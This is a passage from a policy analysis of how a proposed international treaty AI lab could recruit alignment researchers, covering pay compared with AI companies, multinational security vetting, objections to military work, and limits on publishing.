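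Even so, the idea is probably right for the first few hires, because early candidates have little else to judge a new lab by. It's also cheap. If the lab paid one senior researcher $1 million a year above the scale and five good colleagues followed, the extra cost would be $200,000 a year for each of them. But some of the five might leave when the senior researcher does.

### Researchers who take less money

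The AISI staff who gave up multimillion-dollar packages are the best evidence that pay isn't all that matters to researchers. Some called their time in government a "tour of duty". Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team in 2026 for the non-profit METR. He says he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but he hasn't said how much they were worth. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that fear of where AI development is heading drove his decision.

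Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, according to The Indian Express. A stake held over that period could have grown more than 200-fold, before dilution from new share issues. Many alignment researchers own shares in AI companies, and if a treaty lab made them sell, they might lose more from the sale than from the lab's lower salaries.

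Refused offers from Meta are harder to interpret, because people who turn down one company for another aren't necessarily giving up money. Tulloch turned Meta down in the summer of 2025 but joined it in October. As a co-founder, he also owned part of a valuable start-up, so he may have refused at first because he hoped to make a fortune from that stake instead.

Stories like these come from people who chose public service or turned down a company. Nobody has counted the researchers who saw AISI's salaries and never applied. Some who did apply may already have been wealthy from earlier jobs. A tour of duty is also a temporary sacrifice, since a researcher can return to industry after two years with a better reputation. MAGIC's non-compete clauses would remove that option, so its staff would give up much more than AISI's staff do.

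### Four years of pay, worked through

Suppose an alignment researcher in San Francisco earns a salary of $400,000 and receives a stock grant worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years. The numbers are invented, but $1 million of stock a year is below the reported average at OpenAI. Assume that tax takes 40% of the salary and half of the stock, and ignore raises, pensions and changes in the share price.

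| Four-year total | Before tax | After tax |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, highest advertised level | $0.78 million | $0.48 million |
| UN P-5 in Switzerland, first step | – | $0.80 million |
| Company salary alone | $1.60 million | $0.96 million |
| Company salary and stock | $5.60 million | $2.96 million |

The UN salary is only about $160,000 lower over four years than the company salary. Living costs hardly change this, because the UN's index puts Switzerland about 5% above San Francisco. Nearly all of the $2.16 million gap comes from the company's stock. The UN offer would therefore seem fairly competitive to a researcher who thinks AI shares are overpriced, but very poor to one who expects them to double.

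Now suppose the researcher is halfway through the grant. Leaving means forfeiting $2 million of unvested stock, or $1 million after tax. If the share price has doubled since the grant, the loss is $2 million after tax. This loss shouldn't be added to the gap in the table, because the unvested stock is already part of what the researcher would earn by staying.

Suppose staying would also bring new grants at the same rate of $1 million a year. At the original share price, the researcher would earn $2.96 million after tax over the next four years by staying and $0.80 million at the lab. If the lab paid for the forfeited stock, the researcher's total there would rise to $1.80 million and the gap would shrink to $1.16 million. The gap would still be $1.16 million if the price of the old shares had doubled, since the payment would double too. Buying out stock makes it easier to leave now, but it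 doesn't replace the grants the researcher would have received later.

These sums describe a lab that competes with companies, and a legal monopoly on frontier AI would change them.

### What a lab could do about it

Closing the whole $2.16 million gap for each of 100 researchers would cost $216 million over four years, if the payments were tax-free. That is less than 1% of the €30–35 billion in the European plan. The lab could afford it, but member governments would have to defend the spending to voters and their own officials.

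The simplest remedy is to pay some researchers outside the scale. AISI does this with a technical allowance, which civil servants can accept because the base salary still fits the normal grades. A much larger allowance would be more visible. A researcher whose pay matched the company package in the example would take home $740,000, more than twice the roughly $304,000 that an under-secretary-general, one of the UN's highest officials, takes home in New York. Other international bodies would soon ask for the same freedom. The lab's engineers would ask for the allowance too, with some justification, since companies pay them at least as well as alignment researchers.

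Home institutions could top up the lab's pay instead. This keeps the high salaries out of the lab's budget, and a company might agree in order to get its researcher back. But two researchers could then earn very different amounts for the same work. Top-ups from governments are worse, since only rich members could afford to make posts attractive to their own citizens. They would also tie researchers more closely to their own governments. The UN forbids its staff to accept pay from governments.

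Buying out unvested stock is probably the most useful remedy for recruiting, because it removes a loss that people would feel on the day they resign. With tax exemption, the lab would need to pay only $1 million to replace $2 million of stock in the example. But taxpayers would be paying large sums to people who are already rich, and the amount would depend on the companies' valuations. If those doubled before the lab opened, the buyouts would cost twice as much. Letting researchers keep their stock while they worked at the lab would cost nothing, but they would profit if their old company did well, which is the conflict of interest that Hogarth sold his shares to avoid.

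The lab could also promise a retention bonus, say $1.16 million after four years. Together with a buyout, this would close the gap in the example. The bonus suits people who want to stay for only a few years, and it doesn't permanently raise salaries or pensions. But if everyone hired in the first year received it on the same day, many might leave the following week, so paying it in yearly installments would be better.

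The lab should pay alignment researchers such bonuses for staying and judge the quality of their research separately. Governments and auditors would probably want to tie the bonuses to results, but a bonus for getting a model approved rewards researchers for missing its faults, and a bonus for each fault found rewards them for reporting trivial ones.

None of these remedies would match the largest offers, and the lab shouldn't try to. A $250 million offer is worth about $125 million after tax, enough to close the gap for nearly 60 researchers like the one in the example.

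## Vetting staff from many countries

Once a researcher accepts an offer, the lab has to decide whether to trust them with its secrets. Governments make this decision by investigating a person's background, then granting or refusing a clearance, which is permission to see classified information. Each government clears its own citizens under its own rules. A lab with staff from nine countries would therefore need either nine governments that trust one another's decisions or some substitute for clearances.

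### What an investigation examines

A candidate for a US clearance fills in long forms, gives fingerprints and may take a polygraph test. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists what investigators look at: finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. A false answer can be a crime. Investigators also interview relatives, friends, neighbours and colleagues, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) by LawAI, a legal research institute.

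A separate official, called an adjudicator, makes the decision by weighing what the investigators found against national guidelines, looking for anything that could make the person disloyal, unreliable or easy to blackmail. Agencies apply these guidelines unevenly. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others may disregard it after several years. LawAI thinks the drug rules could disqualify or put off many people in Silicon Valley.

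Non-citizens can't get a US security clearance. One reason is that the guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, which a foreign citizen doesn't owe. Investigators also can't easily check someone's life abroad, and the government has little power over a person who goes home. A non-citizen with a rare skill can sometimes get a limited access authorisation, but not for Top Secret material. LawAI leaves non-citizens out of its study but acknowledges that they are a significant share of AI experts in America.

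The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees US vetting, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that a clearance takes an average of 148 days for high-risk posts, which include Top Secret ones, and 85 days for moderate-risk posts. These averages exclude the slowest 10% of cases. Contractors' employees wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a trade site, reports 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. LawAI says that Top Secret clearances with access to the most restricted intelligence often take a year or more.

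All these figures may be inaccurate. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a job-board article, congressional auditors found in December 2025 that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate.

The averages also hide some very slow cases. In the council's latest quarter, high-risk investigations took 67 days on average for the fastest 90% and 82 days for all of them. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged about seven months:

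(82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217 days

A researcher who has lived in three countries and has parents in a fourth would probably be in that tenth, and a treaty lab would recruit many such people.

### How multinational bodies share clearances

NATO relies on its members to investigate and clear its staff. If a Dutch engineer takes a NATO job that involves documents marked SECRET, NATO asks the Dutch national security authority to confirm that she has a clearance. If she doesn't, the Dutch services investigate her under Dutch law, but to at least the minimum standard that all members have agreed on. The Netherlands then sends NATO a certificate, and NATO briefs her on its rules and gives her the documents her job requires. The Dutch authorities must renew the clearance within ten years, or within five for NATO's highest level.

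The EU divides the job slightly differently. The authority in the official's home country investigates and tells the EU institution whether it can vouch for them, and the institution then decides whether to grant access. If the official has lived in another country, the home authority asks that country for help. Both systems depend on a member state vouching for its own national, so neither has an easy route for an Indian researcher who lives in Paris.

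Countries outside a common system can sign a bilateral security agreement. A typical one matches up the two countries' secrecy levels and requires each to protect the other's documents as it would its own and to accept the other's clearance certificates. It doesn't require either country to share anything.

The Five Eyes states (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) go further. Their cooperation grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War, and their intelligence agencies now routinely host one another's staff. Over decades, each agency has learned how the others vet people and what they do when something goes wrong. Even so, each country keeps some material for its own citizens. A country can also lose some access for reasons unrelated to vetting. In 1985, the United States cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand after New Zealand refused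 visits by ships that might carry nuclear weapons.

### Depending on the weakest vetting

In all these arrangements, the receiving side usually sees a certificate and not the file behind it. The United States relied on Britain's word when it admitted Klaus Fuchs to the Manhattan Project, and he passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. NATO inspects how its members protect its secrets, but inspections can miss a lot. In 2009 an Estonian court convicted Herman Simm of spying for Russia. He had headed the Estonian office responsible for protecting NATO's secrets and issuing clearances.

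One member country's poor vetting can account for most of the risk of a spy. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people can reach the model weights. Ninety come from countries where one cleared person in 10,000 is a spy, and ten come from a country where one in 100 is. The chance of at least one spy is 0.9% among the ninety and 9.6% among the ten. Vetting the ninety more strictly would do almost nothing to reduce the total risk. The lab would do better to help the tenth group's country improve its vetting, or to give its nationals work away from the weights until it has.

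### Two memberships that could use clearances

A lab limited to the Five Eyes could start with existing clearances and working habits. It would still need an agreement on AI secrets, but the agencies know one another well. The main drawback is a smaller pool of candidates, since a Five Eyes rule would exclude at least as many people as a rule admitting nationals of MacAskill's nine founding states. Naturalised citizens from China or India would be eligible, but many would face slow investigations because of their relatives abroad.

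The nine founders are the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which makes 36 pairs of countries. Five Eyes practice and NATO membership cover 17 of these pairs. The other 19 involve Japan or South Korea, or link Australia or New Zealand with Germany or the Netherlands. Some of those 19 already have bilateral agreements, including the United States and Japan, and the United States and South Korea. But Japan's clearance system for economic secrets began only in 2025, so its partners have had little time to judge it.

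Writing one standard into the treaty, as NATO did, would be simpler than filling the gaps one pair of countries at a time. The lab would also need inspectors whom every member accepted, and the right to refuse a person whom a member had cleared, which the EU already gives its institutions. That right would help if a small member's security service came under political pressure to approve a candidate.

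### What AI companies do now

AI companies employ people from many countries who don't have security clearances. Gekker and colleagues say that ordinary commercial background checks cover little more than criminal records and past employment. Google and OpenAI had stepped up screening of staff and recruits by June 2024, according to Euro2day's *Σκανάρει υπαλλήλους η Silicon Valley, φόβοι για κατασκοπεία από Κίνα*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report.

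Companies also restrict what employees can access. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes OpenAI's use in 2025 of fingerprint scans, offline research areas and "information tenting", under which only people formally admitted to a project could discuss it. This frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

The system evidently had gaps, since NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI venture. No court has convicted him. If the charge is true, a check at hiring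 might still have found nothing, because someone could have recruited him later.

The US government briefly imposed a much blunter rule in June 2026. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a Commerce Department letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing two of its models to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access, according to Homeland Security News Wire's reprint of the article. The department lifted the controls 18 days later. A treaty lab's foreign staff could lose access just as suddenly if the host state kept the power to impose such rules.

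A week before the letter, a presidential memorandum had offered AI companies government help with vetting. Gekker and colleagues suggest two ways to provide it. The government could extend clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, or it could carry out selected parts of an investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. The second option suits a treaty lab better because it needn't exclude non-citizens. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly restrictive rules can slow research and make an organisation less attractive to top talent.

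Another proposal, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), would sort a company's staff into five levels according to their access to models and critical infrastructure. People at the lowest level would get a basic check. At the top two levels, the company would interview the employee and their references, and those with the most access would work under intensive monitoring. Two people would have to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models. The standard describes this as the closest a private company can get to a government clearance, but says companies may need government help to stop the most capable spies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that even world-class personnel security can't remove the risk from foreign agents.

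### A lab that includes both the United States and China

The United States and China have no agreement to accept each other's security clearances, and a treaty could hardly create the necessary trust. Chinese law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, so American officials would learn little from a Chinese certificate of reliability. Chinese officials would have similar doubts about an American one. Neither country could send investigators to the other to interview a candidate's neighbours.

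But a joint lab would need to protect different things. If both governments owned the model, an American researcher wouldn't be betraying a secret by showing a Chinese colleague how it worked. The dangers would be that either government took a private copy, secretly altered the model, or let the weights reach a third party. A researcher's allegiance would matter less than whether any one person could do these things.

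The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has long employed people from rival states without a shared security clearance. Staff see only what their work requires and must keep what they learn confidential, even after they leave. A state can keep its most sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors examine it. Outside laboratories analyse coded samples without knowing which country they came from. States can also refuse particular inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the most experienced ones.

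Nationality does matter at the IAEA when the secret is dangerous enough. When inspectors obtained nuclear weapon designs in Libya, the agency left them to specialists from countries that already had such weapons. The IAEA also has an easier task than a treaty lab would, because it mostly handles secrets that belong to its members, who can limit what it learns. A treaty lab would produce its own secrets, and its researchers would work with them every day.

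Parts of the IAEA's approach would still work. Interpretability researchers could study the weights in a secure room without being able to copy them. Outside testers could receive models under code names, with no information about how the lab trained them. But letting governments refuse individuals would be riskier than it is at the IAEA, which can usually send another inspector. A government that could veto any researcher without giving reasons might use this power to remove its critics.

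The lab could also vet people itself, much as the SL5 standard proposes. Applicants would agree to interviews and share their financial records, and the same rules would apply to every nationality. Such checks could find debts, false qualifications and undeclared jobs. They would be much worse at finding a trained agent, because the lab would have no police powers or intelligence files. It could ask both governments to search their files, but neither would want to reveal what it knew about its own agents.

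Rules about access are more promising because they protect the lab even when vetting fails. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he copied secret files from the US National Security Agency. Anne Neuberger, later the agency's chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency then began to require two people to approve high-risk tasks and to monitor staff for unusual activity. A US–China lab could require one approval from each side before anyone moved or changed the model's weights. Stealing the weights through an approved transfer would then require collusion between people whose governments distrust each other.

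The lab could combine this with compartmentalized access to information, so that few people knew both how to train the model and how to get past its protections. Checks would also have to continue after hiring. The US government has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which relies partly on automated record searches. A joint lab couldn't do this equally well in both countries, but it could monitor its own computers without any government's help.

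This is enough to run a joint testing programme, and perhaps to protect the weights. It wouldn't stop people from remembering what they had learned, so each government would have to accept that the other would probably gain the lab's general methods.

Hausenloy and colleagues, who designed MAGIC and want both countries to take part, cite other precedents for strict vetting. They write in a footnote that CERN scientists who work with classified information need a SECRET clearance, but they give no source, and the claim is probably wrong about CERN. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, and CERN's users register without a background investigation. Some CERN scientists may hold clearances from their own governments for other work. Hausenloy and colleagues also say there that the IAEA does the monitoring at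 nuclear facilities that MAGIC would copy, but states and plant operators carry out the checks, while the agency publishes guidance on insider threats.

### From offer to first day of work

The delay depends mostly on whether people can start before the final decision. In the United States, agencies can make a preliminary decision from forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks while the investigation continues. This took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts in the latest quarter. About 80% of people the government vets don't have to wait for the final decision, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That figure is based on incomplete data and includes many low-risk jobs, so it's a poor guide to how many AI researchers could start early.

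After the decision, a newcomer still needs a badge, a computer and accounts. LawAI says getting these normally takes a few weeks, and the table is based on an assumed three weeks.

Nobody seems to have counted the candidates whom vetting drives away. The Performance Accountability Council says that many qualified people have given up on government jobs because of it, but gives no number. The last two columns of the table therefore use invented rates. They start with 100 people who have accepted an offer. Ten refuse to undergo the investigation, and a tenth of the rest eventually fail it, which leaves 81. Of those still waiting, either 5% or 10% take another job each month:

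people who start = 81 × (1 − monthly loss)^(months of waiting)

| Route | Days to decision | First day of useful work | Start, at 5% monthly loss | Start, at 10% monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing US clearance, moved within the defence department | 2 | Day 23 | 81 | 80 |
| US preliminary decision, high-risk post | 24 | Day 45, with limited access | 78 | 75 |
| Full US process, fastest 90% of high-risk cases | 148 | Day 169 | 63 | 49 |
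| Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee | 243 | Day 264 | 54 | 35 |
| The same, with 90 more days for enquiries abroad (invented) | 333 | Day 354 | 46 | 26 |

At the lower loss rate, 54 of the 100 candidates remain after a contractor's wait, close to the half used in the earlier hiring example. Letting people start after a preliminary decision would raise hiring in that example from about 11 researchers a year to nearly 16. The gain is larger at the 10% rate, which is probably more realistic for the best candidates because other employers keep making them offers.

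Letting staff start before they have full clearance helps only if they have useful work to do in the meantime. LawAI reports that some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that the clearance is hardly worth having. An alignment lab is better placed than an intelligence agency because newcomers can do real research on older or openly available models. Someone hired to test behaviour could begin with those and move to the newest model once cleared. An interpretability researcher could also practise on open models, but would need clearance before studying the weights they had joined the lab to work on.

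The lab could also begin vetting before it has vacancies. LawAI suggests that the US government clear outside experts in advance and let them keep their normal jobs until a crisis. A treaty lab could do the same with its first few hundred candidates while governments are still ratifying the treaty. A first Top Secret clearance costs the government more than $5,000, so clearing 300 people would cost at least $1.5 million, even if half of them never joined.

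## Winning over researchers who object to classified or government work

Some researchers who could pass vetting would still refuse to apply. They have four different objections, which people often confuse. Some don't want to help build weapons. Some distrust a particular government but might happily work for another. Some dislike secrecy, and some expect any government employer to give them too much paperwork.

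A treaty lab could ban military work, and shared control might reassure people who distrust one government. But the lab would need secrecy to protect its model weights. It would probably also have more paperwork than a national lab, because several governments would want reports and audits.

### Surveys of AI professionals

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* reports a survey of how people with AI skills at American companies felt about working for the US Department of Defense. Aiken, Kagan and Page, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020, and 160 replied. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the department, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

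When asked to give the best reason against such work in their own words, 59% of respondents mentioned doing harm. Limits on research, such as being unable to publish, came next. These worries varied with how respondents felt about the department. In a separate question that listed drawbacks, nearly all of the 17 respondents who felt negative about it chose discomfort with how it would use their work, and only one (6%) chose clearance requirements. Respondents who felt positive were much more likely to choose clearances or underfunded projects.

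If this small sample is representative, easier clearances would persuade few people who object to weapons, and a ban on weapons would do little to win over people who mainly dislike the working conditions.

Respondents with negative and positive views of the department also differed in what would make them more willing to work for it. Administrative or non-combat projects were chosen by 45% of the negative group and 25% of the positive group, while a growing foreign threat was chosen by 9% and 40%, respectively. Both groups most often chose the chance to provide a global benefit, such as disaster relief.

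The results on trust are encouraging for an international lab. The 75 people who answered this question trusted intergovernmental organisations and the EU to develop AI in the public interest more than they trusted the US government, its military or American technology companies. A 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences also found high trust in international organisations and low trust in national militaries. Those researchers overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military uses, especially logistics.

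A larger survey by RAND, an American research organisation, also found that the type of military use matters. RAND questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. CSET's later comparison of the two surveys found that 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with protective uses, such as shooting down unmanned weapons and helping in natural disasters.

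These surveys are old and had very low response rates (4% for CSET's and 1.1% for RAND's). They also covered AI or software workers in general. Alignment researchers may worry more about misuse than the average engineer, or be more eager to influence what governments do with AI.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to find out whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflected researchers' opinions. People who sign open letters in protest may likewise not be typical of their colleagues.

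### What researchers have done

The best-known protest was over Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017 to build software that detects and classifies objects in images. Google had an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and several resigned. Google then announced it wouldn't renew the contract and wouldn't support AI for weapons.

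According to press reports at the time, about 4,000 employees signed and about a dozen resigned, or roughly one in 300 signers. The protest still succeeded, because Google had good reason to fear losing more people. Microsoft's employees had less success when they asked the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a large Defense Department cloud computing contract, which Microsoft won in October 2019.

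Company limits on military work have since weakened. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. Anyone who joined Google because of that promise could rely on it for less than seven years. A treaty lab would be more convincing if its limits were written into the treaty, where no single director or government could change them.

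The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department shows how a researcher might object to certain uses of AI without objecting to government work. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department but did not allow its models to control fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline in late February to grant broader access or risk losing the contract, and Anthropic refused.

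Many employees of other companies supported Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that two coalitions, including workers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked their own employers to refuse the department's demands too. Anthropic did defence work and wanted to continue on its own terms, so a treaty lab with similar limits might attract people who would refuse an unrestricted military project.

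The dispute also shows why researchers might doubt such limits. A government that has paid for a model may later demand uses it had agreed to exclude, and the lab would find it harder to refuse if that government also hosted it and controlled the data centres. Voters might give the lab some political support. In a Change Research poll of 1,541 registered American voters in March, nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

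### Whether international status helps recruitment

MacAskill, writing for Forethought, argues that reluctant American researchers would be more willing to join the project and accept burdensome security if it were international. The survey results on trust support part of this argument, because people who trust international organisations more than their own government may well prefer a lab that several countries control.

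But researchers who trust an organisation to develop AI may not want to work there. More than 75% of CSET's respondents trusted their current employer a fair amount or a great deal, so many of them had little reason to leave.

CSET also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing MacAskill's claim. Each respondent read about one hypothetical Defense Department contract that their company might bid for, then said how willing they would be to work on it. The contract was for predicting extreme weather for disaster relief, augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, or office administration. The weather and headset contracts each had two versions, one for American use and one in collaboration with US allies.

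The project's purpose mattered much more than who took part. Of the 21 people offered the American disaster relief project, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of the 19 offered the American battlefield project. Adding allies made no significant difference. Of the 26 people offered the allied relief project, 81% were willing to work on it.

This result doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from international status, because the groups were so small. A rough margin of error for the five-point difference between the relief projects is:

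1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 21 + 0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 26) ≈ 0.21

The true effect of adding allies could range from a loss of about 26 percentage points to a gain of about 16. The experiment also kept the Defense Department in charge, whereas a lab with its own treaty, director and staff might seem much less American.

MacAskill's proposed lab would still look fairly American, since the United States would have most of the votes and the other founders are its allies or close partners. Deploying a model counts as a major decision, so the United States couldn't approve a military use alone. But the nine founders together would hold 67% of the votes, just enough to approve one over everyone else's objections. A researcher who objects to weapons might see little difference between working for one military power and working for nine countries that cooperate on defence.

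Adding China would make the lab look less like an American alliance, but it could put off other researchers. In CSET's survey, the Chinese government was the least trusted organisation listed, and most respondents didn't trust it at all. Leaving China out could put off researchers like Yao, who left Anthropic partly over its statements about China.

An international lab could also lose people who want to serve their own country. When CSET's respondents gave reasons for working with the Defense Department, the specific kind of good they named most often was doing good for the country. Half of those with positive views chose advancing the department's mission as a benefit. Some of them might think a lab that shared its models with eight other governments was a worse cause.

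The security part of MacAskill's claim has weaker support. The people in CSET's survey who were most bothered by clearances already felt positive about the department, so reassuring them about who controls the project wouldn't address their complaint. They would still wait months for a clearance decision and work in a guarded building. International membership might make this worse. MacAskill lists extra bureaucracy as a disadvantage compared with an American government project, and says that having more participants could make security harder.

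### Support for international action

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 employee statement on tools for slowing AI, is the best recent evidence that many people at AI companies want governments to act together. Its signers are unlikely to object to all government involvement in AI.

But the statement contained no call for a joint laboratory. Some people may have signed it because they hope to keep working at Anthropic or OpenAI under better rules, and a treaty lab with a monopoly would end those jobs. Others may want AI development to slow down and not want to build frontier models for anyone.

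Few of the roughly 1,300 signers may act on their views. If one in 300 did, as at Google in 2018, a treaty lab would gain about four recruits. That rate is probably too pessimistic, because the Google employees resigned in protest, while the lab would offer people a new job. But even if a tenth of the signers applied, many of the 130 applicants would be engineers or managers with no experience in alignment research.

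The statement may be more useful for deciding whom to call than for estimating how many will join. Even if all the signers worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or xAI, they would make up at most about 12% of the staff Glass.ai counted at those companies. Before governments settle the treaty, a recruiter could ask the alignment researchers among the signers which employer, members and limits on military use they would accept.

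### How urgency changes minds

People may accept work in an emergency that they would otherwise refuse. *IV. The Project*, an essay in Situational Awareness by a former AI company employee, predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. In its scenario, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site out of a sense of duty to the free world and all of humanity, despite extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

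The author says that most of his friends in San Francisco, once they consider it, find it obvious that there will be a government project. But they may expect one without being willing to join it, and friends of someone who favours the idea may not be typical. The essay also appeals mainly to fear of China. In CSET's survey, that appeal swayed people who already liked the Defense Department far more than it swayed those who didn't.

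Urgency can lead scientists to accept strict government control. During the Second World War, hundreds of them moved to Los Alamos, a remote laboratory in New Mexico where the United States designed the first atomic bombs. The army censored their letters and restricted their travel. Many came because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and some had fled Nazi rule and knew the danger firsthand.

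Urgency didn't remove every objection. The army had planned to make the scientists officers, but Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists the laboratory badly wanted, opposed military control. The University of California ran the laboratory instead, with civilian scientists. Bacher joined and said he would resign if it became military. Rabi agreed only to advise, partly because he had important radar work and partly because he didn't want physics to culminate in a weapon of mass destruction, an objection that civilian control couldn't address.

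Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. He had joined the work because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In a 1985 account, he wrote that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said at a dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave.

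Security officers produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to give secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that much of it was false, and they let him leave the Manhattan Project on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues the real reason. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience before the bomb was finished.

The other Manhattan Project scientists had the same reason as Joseph Rotblat to reconsider their work once Germany was no longer a threat. In Rotblat's account, many stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. An emergency can bring reluctant people into a project, and most may stay after their original reason for joining is gone.

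A treaty lab could not count on this kind of loyalty. Los Alamos ran for little more than two years before the war ended, while a treaty lab might need the same people for ten. And if the treaty stopped the race between the United States and China, researchers who had joined to win it would have less reason to put up with monitoring. People who joined because they thought advanced AI was dangerous in anyone's hands would probably stay longer, since a treaty alone wouldn't solve that problem.

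### Terms that might win people over

A ban on military work would matter most to people who object to weapons. It could cover all military work, as at CERN, or only the uses most researchers reject. Anthropic's two conditions are an example of a narrow ban, and RAND's results suggest that a rule against unsupervised lethal force would address the most common worry. A complete ban would win over more researchers, but governments would be less willing to fund the lab. Military work would also be hard to define in cybersecurity, where the same model can find a weakness to fix it or to attack it.

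Members could also use the lab's methods in their own military projects, so a ban that covers only the lab's models may not convince sceptics. The founders would need to write any ban into the treaty from the start, because under MacAskill's voting rules the United States alone could block adding one later as a limit on the model's values.

People who distrust a particular government will probably care more about who can check the lab than about its stated values. The Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. CSET asked 72 people whether this changed their willingness to work for the department, and more than half said no. About two-thirds hadn't heard of the principles. Inspectors from several countries, with access to records of how each member used the models, might be more persuasive. The lab would also have to tell candidates about the inspectors before they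 decided whether to apply.

The lab has less to offer people who dislike secrecy. A majority of CSET's respondents said that funding only basic research would make them more willing to work with the department, so an open research division might attract some of them. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue for a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, so their preference for civilian control doesn't come from hostility to the military. Their argument concerns public trust rather than recruitment, and they think that attempts to keep knowledge about AGI secret will probably fail. A lab that must keep its weights secret could copy Apollo's civilian leadership more easily than its openness.

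Researchers' objections to bureaucracy may be the easiest to address without changing the treaty's purpose. RAND's *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* notes that people often cite cultural differences as a cause of the divide over military AI, though no earlier study had examined them empirically. If researchers' main complaint is slow approval for computers or travel, the lab could let contractors manage their daily work, much as the University of California did at Los Alamos. Member governments would then have to accept fewer reports.

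Researchers would also want a right to object if the lab's purpose changed after they joined. CSET asked what people would do if their employer bid for the contract in the experiment. In the battlefield versions, the most common choice was to avoid working on the project, and few people said they would resign or protest in public. A rule that let staff refuse a particular task without losing pay or promotion would therefore suit many objectors. It would disrupt the lab little if only a few people used it, but it would help objectors less in a lab with one central model, because almost everyone's work could contribute to the model's military use.

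Staff would also need someone outside the lab to hear their objections. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly announced surrender terms. They sent the petition through official channels, and Truman didn't see it before the bombing. A treaty lab could let researchers take objections directly to the council of member states, which would have to reply by a deadline. Researchers could then object without revealing secrets to the public, and no single government could hold up the complaint.

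## Deciding what researchers may publish

Limits on publishing were among the main objections to defence work in CSET's survey. Published papers are most of what a researcher can take from one job to the next. Universities and companies elsewhere can read them, see who has built on them, and make an offer. A secret report does much less for its author's reputation outside the lab. Publishing also exposes mistakes, because outside researchers with no stake in a result try to repeat it.

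Alignment research especially needs outside checks. If a treaty lab announces that its newest model isn't hiding anything, outsiders can't judge the claim unless they know how the lab tested the model.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

Economists have tried to measure the value of publishing by how much pay scientists sacrifice for it. Simply comparing salaries across people is misleading, because the ablest scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) avoids this problem by using postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers at once, and comparing the offers that each person received. In simplified form:

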